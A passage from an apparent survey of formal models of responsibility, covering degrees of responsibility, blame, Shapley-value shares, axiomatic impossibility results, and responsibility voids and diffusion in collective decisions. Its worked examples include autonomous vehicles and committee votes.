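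This is the strongest reason for leaving intention out of the conditions for responsibility. Neither Beckers's three conditions nor most strategic definitions include it. Ramírez Abarca observes that most formal frameworks use only causal agency, knowledge and alternative possibilities. These are enough to cover the doctor who did not read the warnings and a manufacturer that accepts a foreseeable risk, neither of whom intended harm. Braham and van Hees require the agent to have intended its *action*, but according to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, Braham and van Hees simply assume that this condition is met. Intending the action is also a much weaker condition than intending the outcome, since the assistant can intend to drive on without intending to collide.

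*Logics of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca, 2023) argues for including intention because people can be excused for what they did unintentionally, for example when someone else forced them to act. But the formal definitions do not reliably capture this excuse. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner point out that someone who acts at gunpoint does so intentionally if the model includes the option of refusing and being shot. The cost of acting otherwise, which their blameworthiness formula already includes, explains the excuse better.

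Intention is more useful for predicting what an agent will do next. In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as a side effect. If Alice had parked elsewhere, Bob would have had no reason to seek out her car, but someone who wanted to destroy it would have looked for another way. Similarly, if a recommender makes its users addicted only as a side effect, an equally engaging alternative may solve the problem. If it relies on addiction to keep them watching, blocking one kind of addictive video gives it a reason to find another.

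## How much responsibility: degrees and shares

When several agents are responsible for an outcome, formal models use two kinds of number to measure how much responsibility each has. A *degree* measures how close an agent came to being decisive, and several agents can have the highest degree at once. A *share* is part of a fixed total, so one agent's share can grow only if someone else's shrinks. If ten people watch a child drown and any one of them could have saved her, each has a degree of 1 but a share of 1/10.

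### How close an agent was to being decisive

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern (2004) give every actual cause a degree of responsibility of 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other variables that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. Anything that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

Suppose a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. No single vote made a difference, but if five voters had switched, the result would have been 6–5 and each of the winner's six remaining votes would have been decisive. So *k* is 5, and every voter has a degree of 1/6. If the actual result is 6–5, no votes need to switch, and each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1.

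The definition builds on the original Halpern-Pearl account, which lets the analyst set other variables to values they never had. For the election, the modified account gives the same numbers if we divide 1 by the size of the smallest cause that includes the vote, since any six of the eleven voters form a cause. The two accounts differ on the gang whose leader orders a murder. Under the original account, the analyst can suppose that the leader stayed at home, in which case a single member's shot would have been decisive. Each member therefore has a degree of 1/2, however large the gang is. Under the modified account, a member's shot is not part of any cause.

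Degrees also depend on which imagined situations the analyst allows. Suzy's degree of responsibility for the broken bottle is 1 if we may hold fixed the fact that Billy's stone did not hit it. But this requires imagining that Billy throws at an intact bottle and misses, which is odd because his aim is perfect. If we exclude that situation, we have to imagine that Billy does not throw. This counts as one change, so Suzy's degree falls to 1/2, while Billy's remains 0.

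Engineers can use the same number to look for weak points. If a component's degree of responsibility for the system's success is 1, the system fails without it. A degree of 1/3 means the system would survive the failure of any two components.

In the car case, the driver, the assistant and the detector are all but-for causes of the collision, so each has a degree of 1. The measure is equally coarse in elections, where the only voter in a 1–0 result has the same degree as each of the hundred winning voters in a 100–99 result, though the hundred might reasonably feel less responsible.

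Chockler and Halpern suggest weighting variables when contributions are unequal. In their example, one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch that can hold 999 pounds, another dumps 100, and the porch collapses. Chockler and Halpern give both people an unweighted degree of responsibility of 1/2, but it should be 1, because the porch would have held if either load had been missing. Weights make no difference here because no other variable has to change. They would help if the porch could hold only 50 pounds. Either load would then be enough to collapse it, so both unweighted degrees would be 1/2, and the weighted degrees would be 0.9 and 0.1.

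### Blame as expected responsibility

To calculate a degree of responsibility, one has to know what happened and how the world works. The agent may have known neither. Chockler and Halpern therefore define an agent's *degree of blame* as its expected degree of responsibility:

blame = Σ Pr(*s*) × (degree of responsibility in *s*)

The sum runs over the situations *s* that the agent considered possible before acting. Unlike Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's blameworthiness, this measure does not include the cost of acting otherwise.

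Suppose Suzy thinks four situations are equally likely. If the bottle is already broken, her degree of responsibility is 0. If her stone and Billy's hit it together, her degree is 1/2. If her stone hits first, her degree is 1, and it is also 1 if Billy doesn't throw. Her blame is the average of these four degrees, 5/8.

In a firing squad of ten with one loaded rifle, the marksman who has the live bullet is responsible to degree 1 and the other nine to degree 0. If every marksman thinks he has a one in ten chance of holding the loaded rifle, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A marksman who was wrongly certain that his rifle held a blank would not be to blame, even if he fired the fatal shot. To avoid such results, one can use the beliefs the agent should have had instead of those the agent held when acting. One can also use the agent's beliefs afterwards. Legal theorists have defended all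 three choices.

The choice of variables can matter a great deal, as the next case shows. Joe sprays insecticide on his cornfield, which raises his neighbour Glenn's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. A cold costs $300, so before anyone falls ill, the expected cost of spraying is $30. Glenn then catches a cold. There is a 2/3 chance that he would have caught it without the spraying, so Chockler and Halpern calculate Joe's blame as 1/3, which suggests damages of $100.

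But this works only if Glenn's resistance to colds is part of the fixed background. If the modeller makes it an endogenous variable, the original account lets us imagine Glenn slightly more resistant, so that his illness depends on the spraying. Joe then has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 even where Glenn would have fallen ill anyway. Joe's blame doubles to 2/3 and the damages to $200. The modified account gives a degree of blame of 1/3 in both models, which is a good reason to prefer it here.

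### Dividing a fixed total

The usual way to calculate shares is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation. Imagine the agents joining a coalition one at a time, in random order. Each agent gets credit for whatever its arrival adds to the coalition's value, and its share is the average of this credit over all possible orders. With *n* agents and a function *v* that gives the value of each coalition, agent *i*'s share is

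Σ [|*C*|! (*n* − |*C*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*C* with *i*) − *v*(*C*)]

where the sum runs over all coalitions *C* that do not include *i*.

Yazdanpanah et al. and Baier et al. both set *v*(*C*) to 1 if *C* contains a responsible coalition and to 0 otherwise. In the car case, suppose responsibility means having had the power to prevent the collision whatever the others did. The driver and the assistant each had this power, so whichever of them arrives first raises *v* from 0 to 1. Each is first in half of the orders, so each gets a share of 1/2. The detector never raises *v*, so its share is 0. If we instead hold the other agents' policies fixed, as in causal backward responsibility, each of the three could have prevented the collision, and each gets 1/3.

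The table compares degrees with causal shares for each person who voted for the winner.

| Result | Degree | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 11–0 | 1/6 | 1/11 |
| 7–4 | 1/2 | 1/7 |
| 6–5 | 1 | 1/6 |
| 100–99 | 1 | 1/100 |
| 1–0 | 1 | 1 |

(Baier and colleagues print 1/4 for the 7–4 vote, but seven equal shares of 1 are 1/7 each.) Unlike degrees, shares distinguish the last two rows. But they depend only on the number of votes for the winner, so they do not show that every one of those votes was decisive at 6–5 and none was at 11–0.

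When the king was poisoned, the groups that could have saved him were NS, ES, WS and NEW. S completes one of those groups when it joins a coalition, unless it arrives first or last, so its share is 1/2. N, E and W have 1/6 each. If we calculate a degree as 1 divided by the size of the smallest responsible group an agent belongs to, all four leaders have a degree of 1/2, since each belongs to a pair. The degree does not reflect that S had three possible partners while the others had only one each.

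Yazdanpanah and colleagues summarise the result as more responsibility for those with more power, and connect power with the size of the pills. The connection with pill size does not hold, because N had 1 gram of poison and gets the same share as E, who had 3. They also claim that if a murder and a robbery both took place, an agent's share of responsibility for "murder or robbery" is the sum of its shares for the two crimes. This cannot be right, because all the agents' shares for each crime add up to 1. The sums would therefore add up to 2, but the shares for "murder or robbery" must also add up to 1.

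An agent's share of responsibility can change greatly with the kind of responsibility being divided. In an example from Baier and colleagues, a prisoner dies if guard 1 loads a gun and guard 2 fires it, or if guard 3 fires a second gun that is already loaded. Guard 1 loads the first gun, guard 2 does not fire it, and guard 3, who has seen this, fires the second.

| What the shares divide | Guard 1 | Guard 2 | Guard 3 |
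|---|---|---|---|
| Forward responsibility, before anyone acts | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Strategic backward responsibility | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Causal backward responsibility, if guard 3 would have fired anyway | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Causal backward responsibility, if guard 3 would have held his fire had guard 1 not loaded | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Baier and colleagues warn against comparing shares across different plays, models or kinds of responsibility. They contrast these shares with Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, which is meant to allow comparisons between models.

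The warning is especially important for machines, because the modeller decides how many agents a machine contains. Suppose we replace the car's assistant with two components, a planner and a brake controller. If either component can stop the car alone, the driver's share of preventive responsibility falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If the car stops only when both components act, the driver's share rises to 2/3 and the components get 1/6 each. The driver behaves the same way in every version, and the driver's degree is always 1. A court that divided damages by Shapley shares would first have to decide what counts as one agent, and a manufacturer would have a financial stake in that decision.

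### From a blameworthy group to its members

Shares can also start from a number other than 0 or 1. In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) consider 100 fishermen who live by a lake. If ten or more overfish, all the fish will die. Each fisherman correctly expects that at least ten others will overfish, so he does too, and the fish die. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula makes each man almost blameless, because his restraint would have changed almost nothing, yet the group seems clearly to blame.

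Friedenberg and Halpern therefore calculate blameworthiness for the group first. They compare the probability of the outcome as things stood with its probability if the group had coordinated in some other way, and reduce the difference according to the cost of coordinating:

group blameworthiness = (reduction in probability) × (*N* − extra cost) / *N*

As in the formula for individuals, *N* sets how much cost matters, and the group's blameworthiness is the highest value over all the alternatives. If no two fishermen speak the same language, coordination is very costly and the group's blameworthiness is close to 0. If the fishermen could easily have imposed a fine on overfishing, the group's blameworthiness is high.

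The next step divides the group's blameworthiness among its members. Friedenberg and Halpern propose three axioms:

- *Efficiency*: the members' blameworthiness adds up to that of the whole group.
- *Symmetry*: renaming the agents makes no difference.
- *Strong monotonicity*: if an agent adds at least as much to every group's blameworthiness in one scenario as in another, its own blameworthiness is at least as high.

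H. P. Young proved in 1985 that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all three.

This only partly solves the fishermen's problem. If the fishermen are all alike and the group's blameworthiness is 1, each man gets 0.01, hardly more than the near-zero figure that seemed unsatisfactory. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is similarly small, at 1/91 when all 100 overfish, because 90 others would have to stop before one man's catch became decisive.

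Efficiency is the axiom most open to dispute. The philosopher David Cooper compared collective responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which comes from the combination of ingredients and cannot be divided among them. The law does not always divide responsibility either. Under joint and several liability, the victim can recover the full damages from any one of the wrongdoers, who then has to seek contributions from the rest. Friedenberg and Halpern reply that the law has aims besides measuring blame, and that blameworthiness may still matter when the wrongdoers divide the damages among themselves.

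The main example is a committee of seven that needs four votes to pass a bill everyone wants. Five members vote no, each for their own reasons, and the bill fails. The first member believed that each of the other six had a 60% chance of voting yes. She also believed that any *n* members could raise everyone's chance by 5*n* percentage points through social pressure, at a cost of 100*n*, and that changing her own vote would cost her another 2,000. The other rows change one thing at a time.

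| Member | Difference from the first member | Committee's blameworthiness | Member's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| Second | Changing her own vote would have cost 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| Third | Pressure would have added only 3*n* points | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| Fifth | The others had a 40% chance of voting yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| Sixth | She voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

On the first member's beliefs, pressure from all seven would have reduced the probability of the bill's failure by 0.453, and accounting for the cost lowers this figure to 0.390. The third member thought pressure less effective, so on her beliefs the committee is less blameworthy, but she is slightly more blameworthy because her own vote mattered more. The sixth voted as she should have but still gets some blame for not pressing the others. The figures in the last column are not shares of a single total,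 because each row uses a different member's beliefs, and dividing a total would require choosing whose beliefs to use.

### Properties that cannot all hold

Hiller, Israel and Heitzig (2021), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription*, take a more general approach. They list properties that a measure of responsibility might have, and prove that some of them conflict. Their own measures give each decision a score between 0 and 1, then combine the scores of all the decisions that led to the outcome. They assign probabilities to chance events but not to other agents' choices. The scores come in three versions:

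- *Guaranteed likelihood*: how far the decision raised the lowest probability of harm that anyone's later choices could still achieve.
- *Risk taking*: how far the decision worsened the best result the agent's own side could still secure, in the scenario where this difference is greatest.
- *Negligence*: the risk-taking score, minus the lowest such score among the available actions.

Their test case is a pair of autonomous vehicles approaching each other on a two-lane road. The vehicles pass safely only if both move to their own right or both to their own left. The second vehicle has to choose without knowing what the first has done.

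| Property | Guaranteed likelihood | Risk taking | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same choice with the same information gets the same score | No | Yes | Yes |
| If one option is sure to be safe and the rest sure to be harmful, choosing the safe one scores 0 | Yes | No | Yes |
| If one option is sure to be harmful and the rest sure to be safe, choosing the harmful one scores 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
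| Every group starts with a strategy that is sure to avoid responsibility | No | No | Yes |
| If harm was avoidable and chance played no part, some group is responsible | Yes | Yes | No |

Hiller and colleagues say that guaranteed likelihood also has the fourth property, but their own example refutes this. If the first vehicle has chosen the wrong side, the second scores 1 whichever side it chooses.

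No measure can have all of the first three properties. If the first vehicle has moved right, then moving right is the second vehicle's only safe option and should score 0. If the first has moved left, moving right is the second's only harmful option and should score 1. But the second vehicle has the same information in both cases, so the two scores should be equal. Hiller and colleagues also prove that no measure can have all of the first, fourth and fifth properties.

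If equal information must mean equal scores, we have to choose between risk taking and negligence. Under risk taking, the second vehicle is responsible for a crash whichever side it chose. Under negligence, neither vehicle is responsible. Negligence seems fairer to the vehicles, which could have done no better. Risk taking is more useful to whoever designs the traffic system, because it shows that something is missing, in this case a rule about which side to drive on. Chockler and Halpern's degree and the strategic Shapley share resemble risk taking here. After a crash, both vehicles have a degree of 1 and a share of 1/2, even though neither could have chosen a side that was certain to protect it.

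Hiller and colleagues recommend combining the scores *r*₁, *r*₂, … of several decisions with the formula 1 − (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂)… . If a machine's operator twice ignores a warning, with a score of 0.9 each time, the formula gives 0.99. Adding the scores would give 1.8, which exceeds the maximum of 1, while the average and the maximum would both stay at 0.9, the same as for one decision. Hiller and colleagues prove that theirs is the only formula that is linear in each score, does not depend on the order of decisions, is unaffected by scores of 0 and always gives 1 if any decision scores 1. But for machines that decide often, the total can be high even when each score is low. A thousand decisions that each score 0.001 give a total of about 0.63.

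### Shares when outcomes depend on chance

Two vehicles reach a snowy junction and neither brakes. Braking would have failed with probability 0.2 for the first and 0.6 for the second. Mu and Najib use the Shapley value to calculate how responsible each vehicle is. For each coalition of vehicles, they calculate the lowest probability of a collision if its members act as they did and the others do their best to avoid one.

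| Who sticks to not braking | Lowest probability of a collision |
|---|---|
| Both vehicles | 1 |
| First only | 0.6 |
| Second only | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.12 |

If the first vehicle joins first, it adds 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48. If it joins second, it adds 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Its responsibility is the average, 0.64. The second vehicle adds 0.08 if it joins first and 0.4 if it joins second, so its responsibility is 0.24. The total is 0.88 rather than 1 because neither vehicle is responsible for the 0.12 chance of a collision that would have remained if both had braked.

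Mu and Najib show that their measure satisfies efficiency and symmetry, and that agents who make no difference get 0. But responsibility can fall when the outcome becomes more inclusive, even if the wider outcome is avoidable, contrary to their claim. Suppose a driver takes a road where she is certain to hit a pedestrian, when she could have taken another with a 0.9 chance of damaging her car and no danger to anyone. Her responsibility for hitting the pedestrian is 1 − 0 = 1, but for "hitting the pedestrian or damaging the car" it is only 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The same case refutes their claim that responsibility for two mutually exclusive outcomes adds up. Anyone who uses the measure should therefore fix a narrow description of the harm beforehand, since a broader one can make responsibility almost disappear.

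They build the measure into a logic called PATL-SR, an extension of probabilistic ATL. Its formulas can state that

- a coalition can make an outcome at least, or at most, as likely as some threshold;
- a coalition can achieve a certain expected reward;
- an agent's responsibility for an outcome, under given strategies, is above or below some level.

Mu and Najib also consider agents that care about both their reward and their responsibility, and look for Nash equilibria, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. In the junction example, suppose braking lowers a vehicle's utility by 1, each unit of responsibility lowers it by 5, and we ignore damage from the crash. By braking, the first vehicle avoids a responsibility of at least 0.48, which would lower its utility by 2.4, so it brakes whatever the second does. If the second vehicle then drives on, its responsibility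 is only 0.08, which lowers its utility by 0.4, so it does not brake. The chance of a collision is therefore 0.2, when it would be 0.12 if both braked. Making agents sensitive to their responsibility helps here, but it has less effect on the vehicle that is worse at stopping, because that vehicle's braking reduces the risk less.

*On Quantitative Analysis of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems* (Mu and Oren, 2026) measures active, passive and *contributive* responsibility without dividing a total among agents. An agent is contributively responsible if it belongs to a group whose actions led to the outcome and which could not have achieved it without that agent. The paper measures each type over the system's possible histories, using a *proportional* measure that counts the relevant histories and a *probabilistic* one that adds up their probabilities.

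Counts and probabilities both have drawbacks. The count changes if the modeller splits one state into two, even if the system is otherwise the same. Probabilities become uninformative over long runs. If an agent succeeds half the time, its chance of succeeding in every round approaches 0 as the run gets longer. So does its chance of never going a hundred rounds without a success, although that task is far easier. Mu and Oren therefore add an *entropy* measure, which is based on how fast the number of suitable histories grows with their length and still separates the two tasks. The measures give different results on a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player cooperates with probability 0.75. The choice of measure therefore matters, but the example gives no reason to prefer one of them.

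### How people judge

One possible reason is agreement with human judgement. In three experiments reported in *Finding Fault* (2012), Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado asked people to assign blame when a team failed at a task. Some members could stand in for each other, while others had to succeed together. When a member failed, people blamed them more if a teammate who needed their success had succeeded than if a possible substitute had. Their judgements depended on how many different ways the member could have become decisive.

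Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility depends only on the smallest number of changes that would make an agent's action decisive. Suppose a team wins if Ann succeeds and at least one of Ben and Carl does too, and all three fail. Ann's failure would have been decisive if either Ben or Carl had succeeded, and Ben's only if Ann had succeeded. One change is enough in each case, so both have a degree of 1/2, even though either of two changes would work for Ann and only one would work for Ben.

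*Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) points out that the degree also leaves out how important a person seemed for the result before anyone acted. Ann was more important than Ben in this sense, because the team could win without him but not without her. The paper's experiment varied this importance and how close people came to making a difference, and the results supported a model of responsibility that uses both.

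The Shapley value also ranks Ann first, with a share of 2/3 against 1/6 each for Ben and Carl. But agreement about the order does not show that people divide a fixed amount of blame. If Carl had succeeded, Ben's failure would have made no difference, and Ann's share would rise from 2/3 to 1 and her degree from 1/2 to 1. To find out which measure matches people's judgments, one would have to add culprits to a case and see whether people blame the first one less.

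## Outcomes for which no one, or everyone, is responsible

Shapley shares divide a coalition's responsibility among its members, so members can receive shares even if none of them is responsible alone. Such a case is a *responsibility void*, in which the outcome was avoidable but no individual is responsible for it. The opposite is *diffusion*, in which several agents are each responsible for the same outcome.

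Some authors call a void a responsibility gap. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, point out that this term has two meanings. In the first, which was Matthias's worry, the agent who made the decision, such as a child or a machine, is not a suitable target for blame. In the second, which is the sense that applies to voids, a procedure combines people's choices in a way that leaves no individual responsible, even if everyone involved is a competent adult.

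### Two brakes and two keys

In the earlier example, the car is so heavy that it stops in time only if the driver and the assistant both brake. They choose at the same moment, and neither brakes. Together they could have prevented the collision, but neither could have done so alone, so neither is passively responsible.

Yet each guaranteed the collision by driving on, so both are actively responsible. In the original car, where either brake was enough, the results are reversed.

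| | Who could have prevented the collision alone? | Who guaranteed it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Either brake is enough | Driver and assistant | Nobody |
| Both brakes are needed | Nobody | Driver and assistant |

Naumov and Tao find both a responsibility void and a diffusion of responsibility in the rule for launching American Minuteman II nuclear missiles. The President has to authorise the launch, and two officers then have to turn their keys simultaneously. The keys are 12 feet apart, too far for one officer to turn both. If the missiles are launched, all three people are passively responsible, since any of them could have stopped the launch. If the country is under nuclear attack and the President does not authorise a retaliatory strike, nobody is responsible for the lack of one, because none of them could have guaranteed a launch alone.

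### A decision that every member opposes

The best-known example of a void involves a committee vote. Suppose a university grants tenure only to candidates who excel in research, service and teaching, and a committee votes on each criterion separately.

| | Research | Service | Teaching | Thinks the candidate should get tenure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second member | No | Yes | Yes | No |
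| Third member | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

The candidate gets tenure even though every member thinks he should not. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, and Philip Pettit uses it to argue that a group can be responsible for a decision when none of its members is.

Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation* (2018), reply that this void depends on a moral rule against insincere voting. If members may vote strategically, each could have voted no on every criterion, which would have done more to keep the candidate from getting tenure.

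In *The problem of no hands*, Duijf and Van De Putte examine whether responsibility voids can survive in procedures based on criteria when insincere votes are allowed. The discursive dilemma then has no void, but they show that other such procedures can have one. They also prove that voids cannot arise if the decision rule is monotonic, which means roughly that meeting an extra criterion never turns a yes into a no.

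Suppose three doctors vote on whether a patient has each of two conditions, and the hospital gives a drug if the majority finds exactly one of them. For a doctor who wants to prevent the treatment, voting that the patient has the first condition helps if the majority finds the second, but can lead to treatment if it does not. No vote is at least as good as another in every case, so nobody is responsible under a definition that requires the agent to have passed over such a vote. Under the tenure rule, voting no on everything is always at least as good a way to prevent tenure, so nobody can be excused for this reason.

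Braham and van Hees find a responsibility void outside committees too. Two friends arrange to meet but forget to say where. Each thinks the other is equally likely to go to Grand Central Station or Café Central, and they go to different places. Neither friend had an alternative that was less likely to contribute to the missed meeting, so on Braham and van Hees's account nobody is responsible for it. If one of them had thought the other was more likely to go to the station but had gone to the café himself, he would have been responsible.

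The next table shows how four definitions apply to these cases. We assume that committee members may vote insincerely and that each thought the others might vote the way they actually did.

| Who is responsible if responsibility means that the agent | Heavy car | Tenure | Missed meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| could have prevented the outcome, whatever the others did | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| could have prevented it, given what the others did | Nobody | All three | Both |
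| guaranteed it | Both | Nobody | Nobody |
| contributed to it and had an alternative less likely to contribute | Both | All three | Nobody |

Each of these voids disappears under at least one other definition, so saying that a case contains a void means little without specifying the definition.

### The price of removing voids

Braham and van Hees ask whether a procedure could rule out voids under their own definition, and find that ruling them out tends to *fragment* responsibility, making different people responsible for different features of the same outcome. In their example, a hiring committee chooses among two social choice theorists, Alice and Ben, and an econometrician, Charlie. The vote is tied, and the chair breaks the tie in favour of Ben.

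The member who voted for Alice is responsible for the department hiring a social choice theorist, because a vote for Charlie would have been less likely to contribute to that outcome. She is not responsible for the department hiring a man. The member who voted for Charlie is responsible for the department hiring a man, but not for it hiring a social choice theorist. Only the chair is responsible for every feature of the result.

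The theorem is that if a procedure never produces a void or fragmentation, it has a dictator, meaning one agent who can force any outcome whatever the others do. It rests on several assumptions:

- There are at least three possible outcomes.
- An agent contributes causally if its choice passes the NESS test.
- Every alternative open to an agent is a reasonable one.
- Any set of outcomes, apart from the empty set and the set of all outcomes, counts as a feature for which someone should be responsible.
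- The strategy most likely to contribute to a feature is also the least likely to contribute to its absence.

The proof considers people who do everything they can to bring about a particular outcome. Someone who does this for *x* is not responsible for *x* failing to happen. Without fragmentation, anyone responsible for one feature of the result is responsible for all of them, so if *x* fails, this person is responsible for none. Now suppose three groups do everything they can to bring about *x*, *y* and *z* respectively. If the result were anything else, nobody would be responsible for any of it, which would be a void. One group must therefore get the outcome it wants, and Braham and van Hees show that it could have done so whatever the others did. Applying the argument to smaller and smaller groups eventually leaves one person with this power.

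The result shows only that a void or fragmentation occurs in some possible play, and that play may be very unlikely. It also covers trivial features, such as whether the new professor is bald. Braham and van Hees reply that the proof does not use every feature, so the problem is unlikely to be confined to trivial ones. They leave open which features cause it.

They would rather accept fragmentation than voids or dictators. One drawback of fragmentation is that people can dispute which features matter most, and therefore who is more responsible. It can also make people responsible for results they strongly oppose. On this account, Floridians who voted for Ralph Nader in 2000 were responsible for George W. Bush's victory, since they could have voted for Al Gore. But in the hiring case fragmentation seems harmless, and even accurate, because the members did support different things.

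### Competition and cooperation

In *The Logic of Responsibility Voids* (2022), Duijf models several conceptions of moral responsibility in a single framework and works out when each rules out voids. A related argument is that voids depend on whether people compete, each asking "What should I do?", or cooperate, asking "What should we do?" and then doing their part.

According to this argument, competition never produces responsibility voids. If the members were right to reason as individuals, they did not form a group that could be responsible, so no responsibility is missing. If they should have cooperated, those who did not are to blame.

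People who are cooperating can still produce a void if their beliefs are justified but false. A footballer may pass to the left because she expects her teammate to run left, while he runs right because he expects the pass to go there. Both are trying to score, and neither expectation is more reasonable than the other. An agreement or a well-known convention would remove the void, because anyone who departed from it would be at fault. Beliefs about the world can also produce a void. Two committee members who must agree may vote differently because each has good reason for a different view of the candidate.

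The conclusion about competition depends on a narrow definition of a void, under which the group itself must be responsible. The driver and assistant of the heavy car may not be responsible as a group. They could still have prevented the collision together, and neither is passively responsible for it.

### When agents act in turn

Some voids disappear if agents choose in turn and know what earlier agents have done. If the second friend knows where the first has gone, he can go there too, so he is passively responsible if they miss each other.

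Shi proves that when two agents move in turn, at least one is responsible for any avoidable outcome, if we count both passive responsibility and Shi's version of seeing to it. One of the agents must make the move that removes the last alternative to the outcome. If that agent could guarantee the outcome at every earlier point, it saw to the outcome in Shi's sense. If it lacked that power at some earlier point, the other agent could have prevented the outcome then, and is passively responsible.

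The theorem needs both notions, and Shi proves that neither is definable through the other in games of this kind. Games with simultaneous choices are different. There, if S*p* means that an agent is responsible for seeing to *p*, its passive responsibility for *p* is equivalent to

*p* ∧ S¬S¬*p*

In words, *p* is true, and the agent saw to it that it did not see to it that *p* was false. It had an action that would have ruled *p* out, but chose another.

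With three agents, voids can return even when everyone moves in turn. In December 2014, while Beach's petition was pending, a member of Montana's legislature introduced a bill that would let the governor grant clemency whatever the board decided. Suppose the legislature rejects the bill and the board then denies the petition. Nobody is responsible for Beach's staying in prison:

- The legislature could neither free him nor keep him in prison by itself.
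- The board could not have freed him. At the start it could not have guaranteed that he would stay in prison either, because the bill might have passed.
- The governor never had the power to free him.

Shi then asks who is responsible for the void itself. This is a question of *higher-order responsibility*, which is responsibility for the fact that someone, or no one, is responsible. The legislature is responsible for the void because it could have passed the bill, which would have made the governor responsible whatever he decided. The board is also responsible for the void, since it could have recommended clemency and left the decision to the governor.

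There may also be voids for which nobody is responsible, but Shi proves that if the original outcome was avoidable, repeatedly asking who is responsible for the void eventually leads to someone. In a game that can end in *n* ways, no void remains at order *n* − 1. At each order, some agent had a choice that would have ruled out the void, and that agent is therefore responsible for at least one of the endings in which the void remains.

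Higher-order responsibility is useful when the agent who acted is not a suitable target for blame. Shi compares the guardians of young children with the designers of autonomous agents. But higher-order responsibility is a poor substitute in Beach's case, because the board denied the petition and seems responsible for his staying in prison, not merely for the lack of anyone responsible for it. It is also unclear why the legislature should answer for the void unless it had a duty to change the law.

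### Procedures that avoid both

Naumov and Tao consider yes-or-no decision procedures in which everyone knows what happened at earlier steps, though several agents may act at once within a step. Counting only passive responsibility, they prove that such a procedure has no voids if and only if it is an *elected dictatorship*, meaning that however the decision unfolds, at some point one agent can guarantee either answer.

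In one example, a dean can decide a question or leave it to a committee of three, which votes by secret ballot. No committee member is ever responsible alone, but the dean always is, because he could have decided the other way himself. The procedure therefore has no responsibility voids, though many people would want the committee to answer for its own decision.

The equivalence fails if there are three possible outcomes, because an agent may be able to prevent each of them without being able to force any of them. It also fails when agents lack information. Someone who draws the short straw could have drawn the long one, but did not know which straw was long.

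Avoiding diffusion also restricts how a group can make decisions. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) shows that when agents act one at a time with full knowledge of earlier moves, every procedure without diffusion is an elected dictatorship. If there are only two agents, one of them is a dictator from the start.

The American veto is a counterexample to the converse. Suppose Congress passes a bill, the President vetoes it, and Congress fails to override him. If we treat Congress as a single agent, it and the President are both responsible for the bill's failure, since each could have made it law. But Congress is a dictator from the start, because it can reject any bill or pass one over a veto.

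Together, the two theorems imply that a yes-or-no procedure of this sequential kind has no voids if it has no diffusion, but only if we count responsibility for both answers. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, count only responsibility for the bad outcome, and let each agent act once in a fixed order. If a board and then a governor must both support clemency to save a prisoner on death row, there is never diffusion for an execution, but there is a void whenever the board refuses.

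Their example of a dance team shows how much the order can matter. Ann, Bob and Charles each choose a red, white or blue costume, and the team is disqualified unless Ann's costume matches at least one of the men's.

| Order of choice | Who is responsible for a disqualification? |
|---|---|
| All at once | Nobody |
| Ann, Bob, Charles | Bob and Charles |
| Bob, Ann, Charles | Ann and Charles |
| Bob, Charles, Ann | Ann |

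The last order avoids both problems, but only because Ann chooses after the men. With three colours, she can always match one of them or neither, so this is another elected dictatorship. Changing the order cannot remove diffusion that exists when everyone chooses at once, because an agent that can prevent the outcome when all choose together can also prevent it in any order.

Checking a procedure is easy if someone has written out every possible course of events, but the list can grow exponentially with the number of agents. Jiang and Naumov therefore describe procedures with a compact logical formula that states which combinations of actions are acceptable. They measure the difficulty of checking by how often the question alternates between "for every" and "there is":

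- *No voids*: for every bad combination of actions, there is an agent with an alternative that would have worked for every choice by those who acted later. This problem is Π₃-complete, which means that it is among the hardest of those with the form "for every, there is, for every".
- *No diffusion*: for every bad combination and every pair of alternatives that two agents might have chosen, there are later choices that would have made at least one of the alternatives fail. This problem is Π₂-complete, one level lower.
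- *Neither voids nor diffusion*: this is also Π₂-complete, so checking for both problems at once is in this sense easier than checking for voids alone.

No known method is fast in all such cases. This is an obstacle to testing large systems for voids in advance, as Hiller and colleagues propose doing.

### Should the group answer for it?

Pettit and others treat voids, in which a group could have prevented some harm but none of its members is responsible for it, as a reason to hold groups responsible. If the group is not responsible either, people could organize themselves so that nobody ever has to answer for the harm they do together. Braham and van Hees assign responsibility only to individuals, but accept that their theorem could be read as showing the limits of that approach.

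Formal models fill responsibility voids too easily when they hold coalitions responsible. Unless chance interferes, all the agents together could have prevented any avoidable outcome, so counting coalitions always removes the void. But the driver and the assistant also count as a coalition, even though as a pair they have no way of making decisions, paying damages or changing their behaviour. Collins, in *Collective Responsibility Gaps*, distinguishes diffuse, teleological and agential collectives, and asks which of them can bear causal, moral or prospective responsibility. A company with its own decision procedure is a much better candidate for blame than the driver and the assistant as a pair.

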